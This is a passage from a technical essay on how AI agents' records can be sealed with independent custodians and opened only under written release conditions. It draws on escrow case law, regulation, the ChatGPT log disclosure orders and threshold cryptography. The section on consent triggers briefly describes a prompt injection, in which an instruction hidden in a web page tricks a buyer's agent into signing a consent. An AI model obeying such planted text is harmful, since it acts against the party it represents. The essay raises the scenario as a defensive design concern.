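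After a competitor of Piksel bought FilmFlex in 2014, FilmFlex appointed another developer, Aditi, and asked Piksel for the source code. Piksel refused. FilmFlex wanted Aditi to start studying the code before the trial, but the High Court of England and Wales rejected the request in *Filmflex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd* (2014). FilmFlex's lawyers had already estimated its possible losses, such as $2.5 million for a replacement system, so Piksel could compensate it later. Nobody could calculate what Piksel would lose if a competitor studied ten years of its know-how, or check how the competitor used that knowledge.

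At the trial two months later, *FilmFlex v Piksel* (High Court of England and Wales, 2015), another judge decided that Piksel had to instruct NCC to release the code. FilmFlex couldn't demand it from NCC directly, because none of the events in the standard form had happened, but the service contract still bound Piksel. Piksel also argued that a right of "access" only allowed FilmFlex to look at the code. The judge disagreed, because FilmFlex couldn't modify three million lines without a copy.

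The buyer and the seller of the pumps could make the same mistake. Their sales contract might promise that the records will be opened in any dispute over quantity, while the label on each record allows this only after a fraud claim. A court could order the seller to consent, but the record would stay sealed if the custodians' program wasn't written to release it by consent. The seller fixes the label when it seals the record, so the label should already allow the buyer and seller to jointly request that the record be opened.

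The ruling before the trial probably carries over to agent records too. Once a competitor has seen the buyer's prices, the disclosure can't be undone, but the harm from a delay is usually financial and can be repaid. A court will therefore tend to keep records sealed until it has decided who is entitled to them.

### Deposits that nobody has tried to build

SourceFile has no duty to check that a deposit is complete, or even that it contains source code. It runs some tests itself, and the customer can pay for full verification. Iron Mountain's *Escrow Verification Services* offers five types of test. Tests generally range from a cheap comparison of the files with a list to a thorough check that builds the program on a clean machine and runs it.

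Most figures on faulty deposits come from Iron Mountain, which sells these tests. Its *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) put the share of incomplete deposits at 66%. Its *Escrow Verification Services FAQ* gives more than 76% for deposits that customers sent in for analysis. The FAQ also reports that 92% of the deposits examined needed more input from the developer before anyone could compile them, and that 38% of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions. In a vendor directory, Iron Mountain cites unnamed studies for a range of 80–90%.

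These numbers don't agree, and customers who pay for a test may have had reason to suspect their vendor. A deposit can also count as incomplete because one small file is missing. The true share is therefore unknown, but it would be unwise to assume that an untested deposit will build. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)*, also from an escrow company, explains that customers may not know how to use the code, or may lack the settings needed to run it on a particular system.

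ASIS International's *With It You Get Escrow* (2005) describes a company, Trans World, whose software developer went out of business. Because Trans World had paid for a thorough verification, it had everything it needed to rebuild the program. According to the article, escrow and verification usually cost just under 5% of the cost of the code.

Bad deposits can go unnoticed for years because releases are uncommon. No reliable public figure seems to exist for how often releases happen. Jordaan, who writes for an escrow company, says in *What to Know About Software Escrow* that most agreements used to sit for years without a release and that releases are now more frequent. Escode, another escrow company, says in *Please Release My Software Escrow* that bankruptcy was the main cause of releases at the end of the dot-com boom and that lack of support is the main cause today.

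The same problem could affect sealed records. A cryptographic proof can show that a ciphertext contains the committed record, but an arbitrator may still not understand the record. Suppose entry 702 reads "item 7714, unit 3, quantity 400", and the tables that explain these codes are in the seller's database. The arbitrator couldn't tell whether the order was for 400 pumps or 400 spare gaskets. The two sides should therefore run a check similar to a test build of source code. Before trading starts, they should seal a test record, have the custodians open it, and ask an outsider to interpret it using only the published format description.

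### When the vendor goes bankrupt

Bankruptcy law can block a release even when the contract clearly allows it. In *Lubrizol* (1985), a US appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology licence. The licensee lost the technology and was left with a claim for money against a company that couldn't pay its debts.

Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If the trustee, who runs the bankrupt company's affairs, rejects a licence for intellectual property, the licensee can choose to keep its rights. These include its rights under "any agreement supplementary" to the licence, which is why SourceFile's contract is described in its own text as supplementary. The protection covers only material that existed when the bankruptcy began. Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner* (2014) recommends that the right to use released code last as long as the original licence,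 in line with section 365(n).

Raymond, who once worked for an escrow supplier, warns that a clause releasing the code when the vendor files for bankruptcy may be void. Section 365(e) generally prevents a contract from changing a bankrupt company's obligations solely because it is bankrupt, and section 365(n) doesn't clearly protect such a clause. An American Bar Association committee nevertheless included one in its 1992 model provisions. Raymond suggests other triggers, such as the trustee's rejection of the licence.

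The other rule is the automatic stay, which bars attempts to take control of a bankrupt company's property without the court's permission. In a 1987 case, a buyer who ended a contract without that permission had to pay punitive damages.

The pump buyer doesn't license anything from the seller, so section 365(n) would probably not help it. A trustee might also argue that opening a bankrupt seller's records takes control of the seller's property, so custodians may need the bankruptcy court's permission first. A release condition based on the dispute over the pumps, rather than on the bankruptcy, would at least avoid the problem with section 365(e).

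### Regulation AT

Escrow customers and vendors agree on the release conditions beforehand. In December 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed to get access to source code by regulation instead. Its Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) would have required firms that traded by algorithm to keep a repository of their source code. The law firm Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* explains that CFTC staff could have inspected the repository without a subpoena.

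The CFTC received 54 comment letters, then 19 more after a public meeting in June 2016. WatersTechnology's *CFTC Chief Counsel Petal Walker Discusses Reg AT's Source Code Proposal* estimated that 90–95% of the regulation had a fair amount of support, but reported universal criticism of the source code provision. The estimate of support looks high, because many letters also opposed registering trading firms and the detailed risk controls.

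In November 2016 the CFTC published a revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading*. The commissioners, no longer the staff alone, would decide whether a firm had to produce its code. A commentary in Markets Media reported that critics still worried about what would happen to the code after a review and saw no valid reason why a subpoena wasn't enough. The commentators knew of no other federal regulation that gave the government access to a company's business plan without a subpoena.

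The CFTC's commissioners voted three to two in June 2020 to withdraw the proposal. They also decided not to pursue rules that would force firms to hand over source code without a subpoena, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). FIA, the futures industry's trade association, quotes Commissioner Brian Quintenz in *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT, Advances Supplemental Electronic Trading Proposal* as calling the original plan a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

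A subpoena matters because a firm can refuse to comply and make the agency ask a court to enforce it. The revised procedure moved the decision to more senior people, but they were still part of the agency that wanted the code. Sealing could have met some of both sides' concerns, since firms couldn't have rewritten their code after a market disruption and the agency couldn't have read it without the custodians' help. But the firms would still have wanted an outside judge. If a release condition lets a regulator request agent records, custodians should give the operator time to challenge the request in court before opening them.

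### How agent records differ from source code

An escrow agent can usually read the whole deposit. SourceFile's agreement requires the vendor to deposit its code unencrypted, except for updates sent over the internet, and only a contract clause keeps SourceFile's employees from looking at it. The agent can therefore easily verify the deposit by trying to build the program. Seven custodians can't inspect sealed records this way, so they need proofs and test records.

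Software deposits can also be out of date. SourceFile's vendors have 30 days to deposit a new version, and NQA's vendor made deposits every quarter. NQA asked for its code about four months after the last deposit, and the old copy was still useful because Jadian had done little work on the program since then. If the seller of the pumps had deposited its records only once a quarter, entry 702 might not have been in escrow when the dispute began, and the seller could have changed it before the next deposit. The seller therefore has to seal each record as soon as it writes it.

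Source code escrow and sealed agent records differ most in what people need the material for. NQA wanted the source code to keep its business running, and it could prove Jadian's failures with emails and meeting notes. The buyer of the pumps needs entry 702 to find out what happened and perhaps to prove that the seller is wrong. The release condition for agent records therefore has to be evidence that the dispute is genuine, such as a claim filed with an arbitrator, rather than proof of wrongdoing.

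## Writing the conditions under which records may be opened

A workable release condition specifies who may request entries, what they have to show, which entries they can get, who receives them, and for what use. It also specifies who is told about the request, how long they have to object, and what happens if nobody answers. A clause that allows opening "in the event of a dispute" would be of little use to the seven custodians, who couldn't tell whether an angry email counts as a dispute, which of the 1,024 entries it concerns, or who may read them.

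### A full condition for the pump records

The buyer and the seller could agree on the following:

1. The buyer or the seller may ask. Anyone else may ask if the arbitrator accepts that one of the agents may have harmed them.
2. The requester must have filed a claim with the arbitrator named in the sales contract. The arbitrator must find that the claim is genuine and that the entries could help decide it.
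3. The request lists entries by number. Each requester can have at most ten entries opened in a month.
4. The arbitrator reads the opened entries first, then passes them to one lawyer for each side.
5. The lawyers may use the entries only for this claim and must delete them 90 days after the final ruling.
6. The custodians post the request in the log and send it to two addresses for each side. If an opened entry names an outsider, the arbitrator informs that person before passing the entry on.
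7. Anyone informed has ten days to object in writing, with reasons. An objection stops any scheduled deletion of key shares.
8. Silence isn't consent, so the arbitrator has to rule even if nobody objects. If no ruling comes within 30 days, a deputy named in the contract decides.

The arbitrator reads the records first because they may name people outside the dispute. If entry 702 names a warehouse worker, only the seller knows this while the entry is sealed, so the custodians can't warn the worker before it is opened.

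Most of the condition can become code:

```
open(entry) only if
    the sender of the request is the buyer, the seller
        or an outsider admitted in the order
    the request and the order both list this entry
    the entry's label allows this type of claim
    the request was in the log 10 days before the order
    the arbitrator signed the order, or the deputy did
        after 30 days without a ruling
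    the order answers every objection in the log
    the order is at most 14 days old
    this month's count for the requester is below 10
    the output is encrypted to whoever signed the order

JUDGMENT: the program checks only that the arbitrator signed it
    the claim is genuine
    the entries could help decide it
    the objections fail
    the outsider may have been harmed

PROMISE: no program can check it
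    the lawyers use the entries only for this claim
    the lawyers delete their copies
```

The code can verify that the arbitrator called the claim genuine, but not whether the arbitrator was right. It also cannot stop a lawyer from remembering a price they saw in the opened records.

Small mistakes in such code matter. If the deputy could sign any request older than 30 days, a buyer whom the arbitrator refused on day 20 could wait eleven days and ask the deputy. Before signing the agreement, the two sides should test the program on a few dozen invented requests, including some it should refuse.

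### From a judge's order to a date

The parties could also use other triggers, some that need human judgment and some that need only code. Those that need only code are easier to check, but also easier to set off deliberately.

A court order takes the most work to check. Few courts sign orders in a form that a custodian's program could verify, so a lawyer has to find the case in the court's register and phone the clerk. Forgery is a danger. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests while posing as police. Two companies with the same owner could also obtain a genuine order by suing each other and agreeing that they need a third company's records. The losing side can block an order for months by appealing. If no country has more than two custodians, a national court can't compel four decryption shares and would more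 likely order the seller to hand over its own copy.

A program can check an arbitrator's signature in a millisecond, but it would also accept a signature made by someone who had stolen the arbitrator's key. Requiring signatures from two of three panel members makes this harder, because a thief would need two keys. A party can stall by refusing to pay the arbitrator, so the custodians' common fund should advance the fee.

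Regulators usually have to give reasons when they request records. A custodian can check that the request comes from the right authority, cites a law and contains reasons, but cannot judge whether those reasons are sound. A seller's rival can prompt such a request by complaining to the regulator about the seller, and the seller can delay it by going to court.

If both sides consent, the custodians need only two valid signatures. People, not agents, should hold the signing keys, because someone could trick the buyer's agent into signing a consent by hiding an instruction in a web page it reads. A large buyer may also pressure a small seller into consenting by threatening to take its business elsewhere, and neither side can consent on behalf of the warehouse worker.

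A program can detect a mismatch between the two sides' commitments without human involvement. The buyer's agent sends a fresh salt with each order, and both sides hash the salt with the order number, item, quantity and price and publish the result. If the buyer recorded 40 pumps and the seller recorded 400, the hashes differ, and the program can compare them without access to either number. The hash has to leave out things like timestamps, because the two sides' clocks won't reliably agree to the millisecond. But either side can cause a mismatch by committing to a wrong quantity, and the program can't determine which side did. A side that wants to prevent a mismatch can publish nothing, so a missing commitment should count as a mismatch after a day or so.

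If a missed payment allows the records to be opened, a program can check for a blockchain transfer itself, but for a bank transfer it needs a signed statement from the bank. The buyer can meet the condition for opening the records by paying a day late, and the seller can meet it by returning the payment. A buyer with something to hide can keep the records sealed by paying the disputed bill.

A date is the simplest trigger. If the clock can be trusted, nobody can forge or block the trigger, but as with a time lock, the records open whether or not there is a dispute.

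Late payments, mismatches and dates are easy to bring about, so they should only entitle someone to request that a record be opened. A person who might recognise a sham should still have to approve the opening.

### Keys for a written condition

In all these cases, the custodians or their programs check the condition, so four custodians who ignore it can open everything. Cryptographers have looked for ways to build the condition into the ciphertext.

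In identity-based encryption, any string of text can serve as a public key. Boneh and Franklin gave the first practical scheme in 2001. Suppose the custodians share the private key *x* and have published pk = gˣ. The sealer hashes the string "entry 702, quantity claim" to a group element *h*, picks a random *r*, publishes gʳ, and derives the symmetric key from e(h, pk)ʳ. Here *e* is a pairing, which satisfies e(hᵃ, gᵇ) = e(h, g)ᵃᵇ. Once the condition is met, the custodians issue hˣ, and the recipient computes e(hˣ, gʳ), which equals e(h, pk)ʳ. Each custodian raises *h* to its own key share, so any four can issue hˣ without reassembling *x*.

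The issued key opens every record sealed to that exact string, including later ones. With the string "quantity claims, March", a single key would open the records of a whole month's disputed orders. That would be convenient in a large fraud case, but it would reveal far too much in the dispute over the pumps, so the string should contain the entry number.

The value hˣ is also a digital signature on the string, of a standard kind called a BLS signature. A sealer can therefore encrypt a record so that the key to open it won't exist until the arbitrator signs "open entry 702". The drand date locks described earlier work the same way. With only this lock, the arbitrator could open everything alone, so the sealer should encrypt each record twice, once to the arbitrator's future signature and once to the custodians, with both needed to open it. Four corrupt custodians could then read nothing without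 the arbitrator. But if the arbitrator loses the signing key, nobody can open the records, so the sealer also needs to let the deputy's signature work in place of the arbitrator's.

The string has to exist when the seller seals the record, but nobody can foresee every kind of dispute. *A framework for Context-Aware Read Authorization over Encrypted Data* (2026) addresses facts that become known only later, such as an emergency. An intermediary that can't read the record attaches the context, and a reader's key works only if the context fits. The security proof assumes that the parties don't collude, which is a strong assumption when one side badly wants a record opened.

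### Witness encryption

Witness encryption, which Garg, Gentry, Sahai and Waters proposed in 2013, would remove the need for key holders. The sealer encrypts the record to a mathematical statement, and anyone who has a proof of the statement, called a witness, can decrypt the record. The statement could be "there is a ruling, signed by this arbitrator, that lists entry 702", with the signed ruling as the witness.

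The basic definition guarantees secrecy only if the statement is false, so it doesn't protect the record in this example. The statement about the ruling is always true, because some string of bits is a valid signature on such a ruling even if the arbitrator never produces it. The sealer would need a stronger guarantee, that nobody can decrypt the record without knowing a witness. Later work gave reasons to doubt that any scheme can provide this for every kind of statement.

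The known constructions for general witness encryption are much too slow. They rely on program obfuscation or related tools, several of which cryptographers have broken. No service appears to use general witness encryption as of late 2026. A general scheme would also leave nobody to notice a sham dispute or correct a badly written condition. Encrypting to a future signature is a special case that works, and it covers most of what the buyer and seller would want.

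### Records that open only if someone broke a rule

A privacy-preserving blueprint handles one narrow kind of condition without anyone having to judge whether it has been met. Kohlweiss and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 for private cryptocurrencies. Each transaction carries a small encrypted field, the escrow, which an authority can read only if the transaction broke a rule. This should hold even if the authority is dishonest.

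Tiwari, Eldridge and Green, in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Blueprints for Threshold Comparison*, built one for the rule "the amount exceeds a secret limit". Suppose a tax office wants to read every order above $42,000 without revealing that limit. It publishes two rows of keys, each numbered from 0 to 10, for the two digits of the amount in thousands. Keys 0 to 4 in the first row and keys 0 to 2 in the second are lossy, which means that nobody, including the office, can decrypt anything encrypted to them. Outsiders can't distinguish lossy keys from working ones. For an order of $48,000, the sealer makes three ciphertexts:

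- the record's symmetric key, encrypted to key 4 of the first row, which the office can open if the limit's first digit is below 4
- a random mask, encrypted to key 5 of the first row, which the office can open if the limit's first digit is 4 or less
- the symmetric key again, encrypted to key 8 of the second row and covered with the mask, which the office can open if it has the mask and the limit's second digit is below 8

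The office cannot decrypt the first ciphertext, but it gets the mask from the second and uses it to open the third. If the order were for $41,000, the third ciphertext would use key 1, which is lossy, so the order would stay secret. The sealer adds a proof that it built everything correctly, so a log operator could reject an entry with a false escrow.

For 32-bit amounts, the escrow is 1,600 bytes and takes 4.42 seconds to make. Tiwari and colleagues also implemented an older design by Kohlweiss and colleagues, whose escrow was 13,472 bytes and took 11.95 seconds. For the month's 1,024 records, the smaller escrows would add 1.6 MB of data and 75 minutes of computing, which is slow but bearable.

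A seller can get around a per-transaction limit by splitting one large order into ten small ones. Banks call this structuring, and US law requires them to report customers who seem to be using it to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit for cash. A scheme by David and colleagues counts the running total instead, but each escrow would take 385 KB if a transaction can be as large as 1,000 units. The tax office could also set its secret limit at zero and read everything, so it should publish a commitment to the limit and let an outside auditor inspect it.

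Blueprints suit rules about a number already in the record. The pump dispute is about the number itself, so no calculation on entry 702 can show whether the buyer's agent asked for 400.

### Allegation escrows

Suppose a sales agent quietly adds a few items to the orders of many small buyers. Each buyer loses $300, too little to justify paying for arbitration, and none knows about the others. An allegation escrow is designed for a similar problem, in which victims of crimes such as sexual harassment may be willing to speak only if others do. It keeps each allegation sealed until enough people have accused the same person.

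Project Callisto ran an allegation escrow service at 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* reports that survivors who visited Callisto's website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, and that the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. Survivors who visited the site were probably already more inclined to report, so the factor of five likely overstates the site's effect.

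Callisto was a single organisation that users had to trust. Arun and colleagues divide each allegation among several independent escrows, so that fewer than half of them cannot learn anything about it even by working together. Each accuser also chooses how many matching allegations must exist before theirs is revealed. If three people accuse the same person and choose 2, 3 and 5, nothing opens, because every group of two or three includes someone who requires a larger group. If a fourth person joins and chooses 3, the allegations with 2, 3 and 3 open together, and the one with 5 stays sealed.

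An accused person could file a fake allegation against themselves to find out whether others exist. Arun and colleagues can't prevent this, but they make it risky. Users register with proof of their real identity and receive a limited number of keys, each good for one allegation. When allegations match, the escrows reveal the identities of everyone in the group, including the faker. The escrows would never reveal a fake allegation with a very high threshold, but it also wouldn't help its author find allegations with lower thresholds. The escrows also file dummy allegations at random times so that the timing of a real one reveals less.

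The small buyers could each file a sealed complaint naming the seller and the disputed entries. Once five complaints match, the arbitrator would receive them all and could order the entries opened. Checking identities matters even more here than at a university because a rival can register five shell companies in an afternoon, so whoever certifies the buyers should check who owns them.

### Regulators and the EU AI Act

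A contract between the buyer and the seller can't take away an authority's legal powers. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months and to give them to authorities on a reasoned request. Articles 19, 21 and 26 limit these duties to logs that the companies control.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to the December 2027 and August 2028 dates given earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. An agent that buys pumps probably isn't high-risk, but screening job applicants is on the Annex III list.

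A provider that deletes its own readable copy and leaves the key with seven custodians could claim that the words "under their control" no longer cover its log. A regulator probably wouldn't accept this from a company that set up the arrangement itself. A provider of a high-risk system should either keep a readable copy for the legal minimum period or write the regulator's access into the release condition. The custodians must also keep each month's key shares until that period has passed for the month's last record.

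### The orders to open 20 million chat logs

The best-documented dispute over opening a large archive of AI logs concerns ChatGPT conversations. The conversations were not sealed, and OpenAI held all of them, but much the same arguments would apply to sealed agent records.

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers agreed after first asking the court for 120 million. In October they demanded all 20 million, while OpenAI wanted to hand over only those matching certain search terms. In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of them with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither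 clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) relied on the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations related to their articles, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. In its updated December brief, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names doesn't make a conversation about someone's immigration status or finances any less private. The users weren't part of the lawsuit and had no chance to object. The court had also protected similar private material in the Times' own chat logs. OpenAI proposed finding the relevant conversations by search terms and matching word sequences, and using data about the rest without revealing their text. In an earlier letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*,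 OpenAI said no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

The judges thought that even conversations without any copied text were relevant, because they could help show how people normally use ChatGPT, which matters to OpenAI's fair use defence. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that satisfied them: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the sample. OpenAI had cited a case in which an appeals court protected wiretapped calls. Judge Stein replied that ChatGPT's users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily, and that no rule obliges a court to choose the least burdensome method. National Law Review adds a practical argument for the order, which is that if one side runs the search,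 the other side can't check whether it found everything.

In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it couldn't search its logs for their articles, although it had already done so. They also allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations. According to the motion, OpenAI kept deleting logs after the court told it to stop, and so had to replace more than a million conversations in the agreed sample. OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Judge Wang called it unusable. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order. In October 2026 it told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment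 motion* (2026), but the publishers say that the replacements skewed the sample.

If the figure of 24 is roughly right, a good search would have spared nearly all the users from having their conversations opened. But the publishers had reason not to trust a search run by OpenAI. Independent custodians and a log of commitments would have removed much of this conflict, because OpenAI couldn't have replaced a conversation unnoticed and neither side would have had to run the search alone. A judge could still have ordered the whole sample opened.

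In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the two sides were to discuss privacy protections for those logs at a confidential conference.

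Custodians should expect such orders. The release condition can require them to inform both sides at once, to wait until any right of appeal has run out if the law allows it, and to open only what the order lists. It could also require the common fund to pay for a lawyer to represent people who don't know they appear in the records. Only OpenAI represented ChatGPT's users, and it had its own reasons to keep the logs closed. Judge Stein's point about voluntary disclosure is weaker for a warehouse worker whose name an agent recorded without asking.

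### Fishing and staged disputes

A buyer with a real complaint about one delivery may ask for the whole month's records in the hope of finding something better. A deposit discourages this. Suppose the requester pays $500 per entry and gets it back unless the arbitrator finds the entry irrelevant to the claim. A buyer who asks for three entries, each with a one-in-ten chance of being irrelevant, loses $150 on average. Someone who asks for ten entries, nine of them irrelevant, loses $4,500, more than twice what the competitor in the earlier example would pay for a whole month's records. The arbitrator should be able to waive the deposit for an injured worker.

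Staged disputes are harder to stop. A rival of the seller could set up a shell company, order ten pumps, complain that the price was wrong, and ask for the entries that show how the sales agent set it. One entry may contain the lowest price the agent was allowed to accept. The deposit doesn't help, because the entry is relevant to the claim. Restricting the entry to the arbitrator and the lawyers helps more, as does letting the arbitrator ask who owns the shell company. A seller that trades with strangers should also keep its price limits out of any record that a customer's complaint could open.

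With a limit of ten entries a month, one requester would need more than eight years to read all 1,024. A rival with ten shell companies gets ten times the allowance, so the seller's records as a whole need a limit too. The enclave policy shown earlier used a single count for the buyer and the seller together, so the seller could request ten trivial entries on the first of every month and leave none for the buyer. The condition above therefore counts each requester separately. An overall limit has the same weakness unless it reserves a few openings for each party. Any limit will also be too low for an honest case about 200 altered orders, but a panel of three arbitrators could raise it for such a case after a longer period for objections.

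### Secret orders and pressure on custodians

A government may order a custodian to help open a record and to tell nobody. If the custodian's program computes a decryption share only after the request has been in the log for ten days, the custodian can't comply in secret without a different program. This works best if the key share is in an enclave. Police sometimes have a good reason for secrecy, such as when a seller would destroy other evidence if warned. The condition could let a judge delay the notice for up to 90 days, as long as the log shows from the start that someone has made a request. None of this helps if the government goes to the seller instead.

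The buyer's lawyers may threaten to sue a custodian that refuses to open a record, and the seller may threaten one that agrees. Custodians have less to fear if the condition leaves them little to decide. They answer a valid order and refuse an invalid one, and the common fund pays their legal costs in both cases. Some may still stall to please the seller, and four who stall can block an opening. The condition should therefore give each custodian a deadline. After it passes, the other custodians publish the names of those who haven't answered, and the buyer can ask a court to compel them.

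Custodians should not approve a request just because its signature is valid. Someone who steals the arbitrator's key could request entries in twenty unrelated disputes on the same night, and every signature would be valid. Any two custodians should be able to suspend an opening for five days, with written reasons, while someone phones the arbitrator to confirm the requests.

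## Opening only the disputed entries

The arbitrator's order lists entries 310, 311 and 702. Whether the other 1,021 stay sealed depends on how the seller encrypted them a month earlier. If the seller used one symmetric key for the whole log and encrypted that key to the custodians, four decryption shares recover the key, and whoever receives it can read all 1,024 entries. Nobody can check an arbitrator's promise to read only three. A thief who copies the key from the arbitrator's laptop a year later can also read the whole month's entries.

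In Shutter and Fairblock, two systems for encrypted blockchain transactions, users encrypt their transactions for a particular block, and the key holders then release one key for that block. Agarwal, Das and colleagues point out in *BTX* that this key also exposes the transactions that didn't fit into the block.

### A key for each entry

The simplest remedy is the hybrid encryption described at the beginning, with a fresh random symmetric key for each entry, which is then encrypted to the custodians' public key. Opening three entries then takes twelve decryption shares. On a typical elliptic curve, a share is 32 bytes and its proof of correctness is another 64, so the custodians send 1,152 bytes in total. The seller can delete each symmetric key after encrypting the entry, so that a later intruder can't find it.

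A key tree saves space when a dispute concerns a run of consecutive entries. The seller starts with a root key K, computes H(K ‖ 0) and H(K ‖ 1), and does the same with each result. After ten rounds it has 1,024 keys, one per entry. Anyone with an inner key can compute all the keys below it, but none of the others. A key three levels above the bottom opens eight entries, such as 305 to 312. A run of eight that starts at 306 needs four keys, for 306, 307–308, 309–312 and 313, because it doesn't line up with the tree. No single key opens only 310 and 311, because 310 shares a parent key with 309, and 311 with 312. The three disputed entries therefore need three keys, or 96 bytes.

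The Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, uses a two-level tree of keys. The operator derives a key for each epoch (a batch of, say, 100 events) from a master secret, then derives each event's key from its epoch's key. An auditor looking into three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't compute any others. But the paper warns that a court that orders the operator to hand over epoch keys gets everything in those epochs. In the pump case, the disputed entries lie in two epochs of 100, so two keys would open 200 entries. Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the epoch's key can derive that key again. The recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging, but these figures leave out the encryption.

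A key tree is awkward when seven custodians share the root. Threshold decryption combines the custodians' results in a weighted product, but hashing has no equivalent, so the hashes of four key shares can't be combined into the hash of the key. Reassembling the root would again let one machine open every entry. The custodians could hash the root by multiparty computation, but a single SHA-256 step takes about 22,000 multiplications of secret bits, and entry 702 is ten steps below the root. The seller could instead encrypt all 2,047 keys in the tree to the custodians, so that four shares of an inner key would open an aligned run of eight entries. This doubles the number of encrypted keys in the log, and someone has to check that each inner key produces the keys below it.

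With threshold identity-based encryption, introduced in the last section, each key the custodians issue opens the entries under one label. On BLS12-381, a curve that supports pairings, each custodian's contribution to a key is 48 bytes, and anyone can check it without a separate proof. If every entry has its own label, such as "entry 702", opening three entries takes three keys. If all the entries for an order share a label, one key opens them wherever they are in the record, but the seller has to fix the labels in advance. Hierarchical versions leave more of that choice for later, because a key for "March, order 5518" also opens entries under every longer label that begins the same way.

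The custodians must not publish their contributions, because anyone who collected four could compute the key. The Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, already avoids this with a service based on a design in *vetKeys* (Cerulli, Connolly and colleagues, 2023). The recipient makes a one-time key pair and sends the public half with the request. As Bottinelli, Lacharité and Samuel (2025) explain in a security review, each node signs a hash of the label with its key share and encrypts the signature to the recipient's one-time key. According to Internet Computer's *VetKeys*, no node ever sees the finished key, and the recipient can check that it is correct. For the pump records, the arbitrator would be the recipient.

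The table assumes that four custodians answer. Its last row is for the batched schemes explained below.

| Method | Three scattered entries | Aligned run of eight |
|---|---|---|
| one key for the whole log | 1 key, 4 shares, 384 bytes, but all 1,024 entries open | the same |
| fresh key per entry | 3 keys, 12 shares, 1,152 bytes | 8 keys, 32 shares, 3,072 bytes |
| key tree held by one party | 3 keys, no shares, 96 bytes | 1 key, no shares, 32 bytes |
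| key tree, every key encrypted to the custodians | 3 keys, 12 shares, 1,152 bytes | 1 key, 4 shares, 384 bytes |
| identity-based, one label per entry | 3 keys, 12 shares, 576 bytes | 8 keys, 32 shares, 1,536 bytes |
| batched | 1 key, 4 shares, 192 bytes | 1 key, 4 shares, 192 bytes |

None of these amounts matters for the pumps, since even 3,072 bytes is smaller than most emails. Fresh keys require the fewest new mechanisms, so they are the best choice for ordinary disputes.

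### One answer for a chosen set

Computation and data transfer start to matter with a court order as large as the one for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. If every conversation had its own key, four custodians would have to compute 80 million decryption shares and send 7.7 GB. Batched threshold encryption lets each custodian send one short answer for a whole set of entries, while all other entries stay closed. The set can be chosen after the sealer has encrypted the entries. Cryptographers developed this method for blockchains, which have to open the transactions in a block quickly without exposing the ones still waiting.

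The scheme that Agarwal, Fernando and Pinkas (2024), in *Efficiently-Thresholdizable Selective Batched Identity Based Encryption, with Applications*, propose would work like this for the pump records:

1. The seller encrypts each entry to its number and a batch label, here "March".
2. When the arbitrator has chosen the entries, anyone can write down the polynomial f(X) = (X − 310)(X − 311)(X − 702), which is zero at those three numbers and nowhere else.
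3. Using public parameters, anyone can compress *f* into a single group element, the digest.
4. Four custodians jointly sign the digest together with the label. The signature is the decryption key.
5. To open entry 310, the arbitrator also needs a proof that *f* is zero at 310. Dividing *f* by X − 310 leaves no remainder, and the quotient supplies the proof. At 703, *f* equals 393 · 392 · 1 = 154,056, so the division leaves a remainder and the arbitrator can't produce a proof.

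Computing the key took about 0.7 milliseconds whether the set had 100 entries or 100,000. Encrypting one entry took 6.4 milliseconds.

In this scheme, the custodians may issue only one key per label, because two keys with the same label can be combined to open other entries. Suppose a second dispute, over entry 705, leads them to issue a key for the polynomial X − 705. At 703 this polynomial equals −2, so adding 77,028 times it to the first polynomial gives zero there. Anyone with both keys can combine them in the same proportions to open entry 703, and can open nearly every other March entry in the same way. The one-key limit hardly affects a blockchain, where each block needs only one key, but it could be a serious problem for an archive, where a month of trading may lead to more than one dispute. *Labeled Multi-Key Batched IBE* (Policharla, 2026) presents the first scheme that allows several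 keys per label. The number of keys has to be fixed in advance, and the public parameters grow in proportion to it.

BTX has no labels, so custodians can open any set at any time. Suppose the largest allowed set has two entries. The custodians share a secret number τ. The public parameters include *g* raised to τ, τ² and τ⁴, but not to τ³. For each entry, the sealer picks a random *r*, publishes *g*ʳ, and derives the entry's key from a mask with the exponent rτ³. The sealer computes this mask using a separate public value, which doesn't help with decryption.

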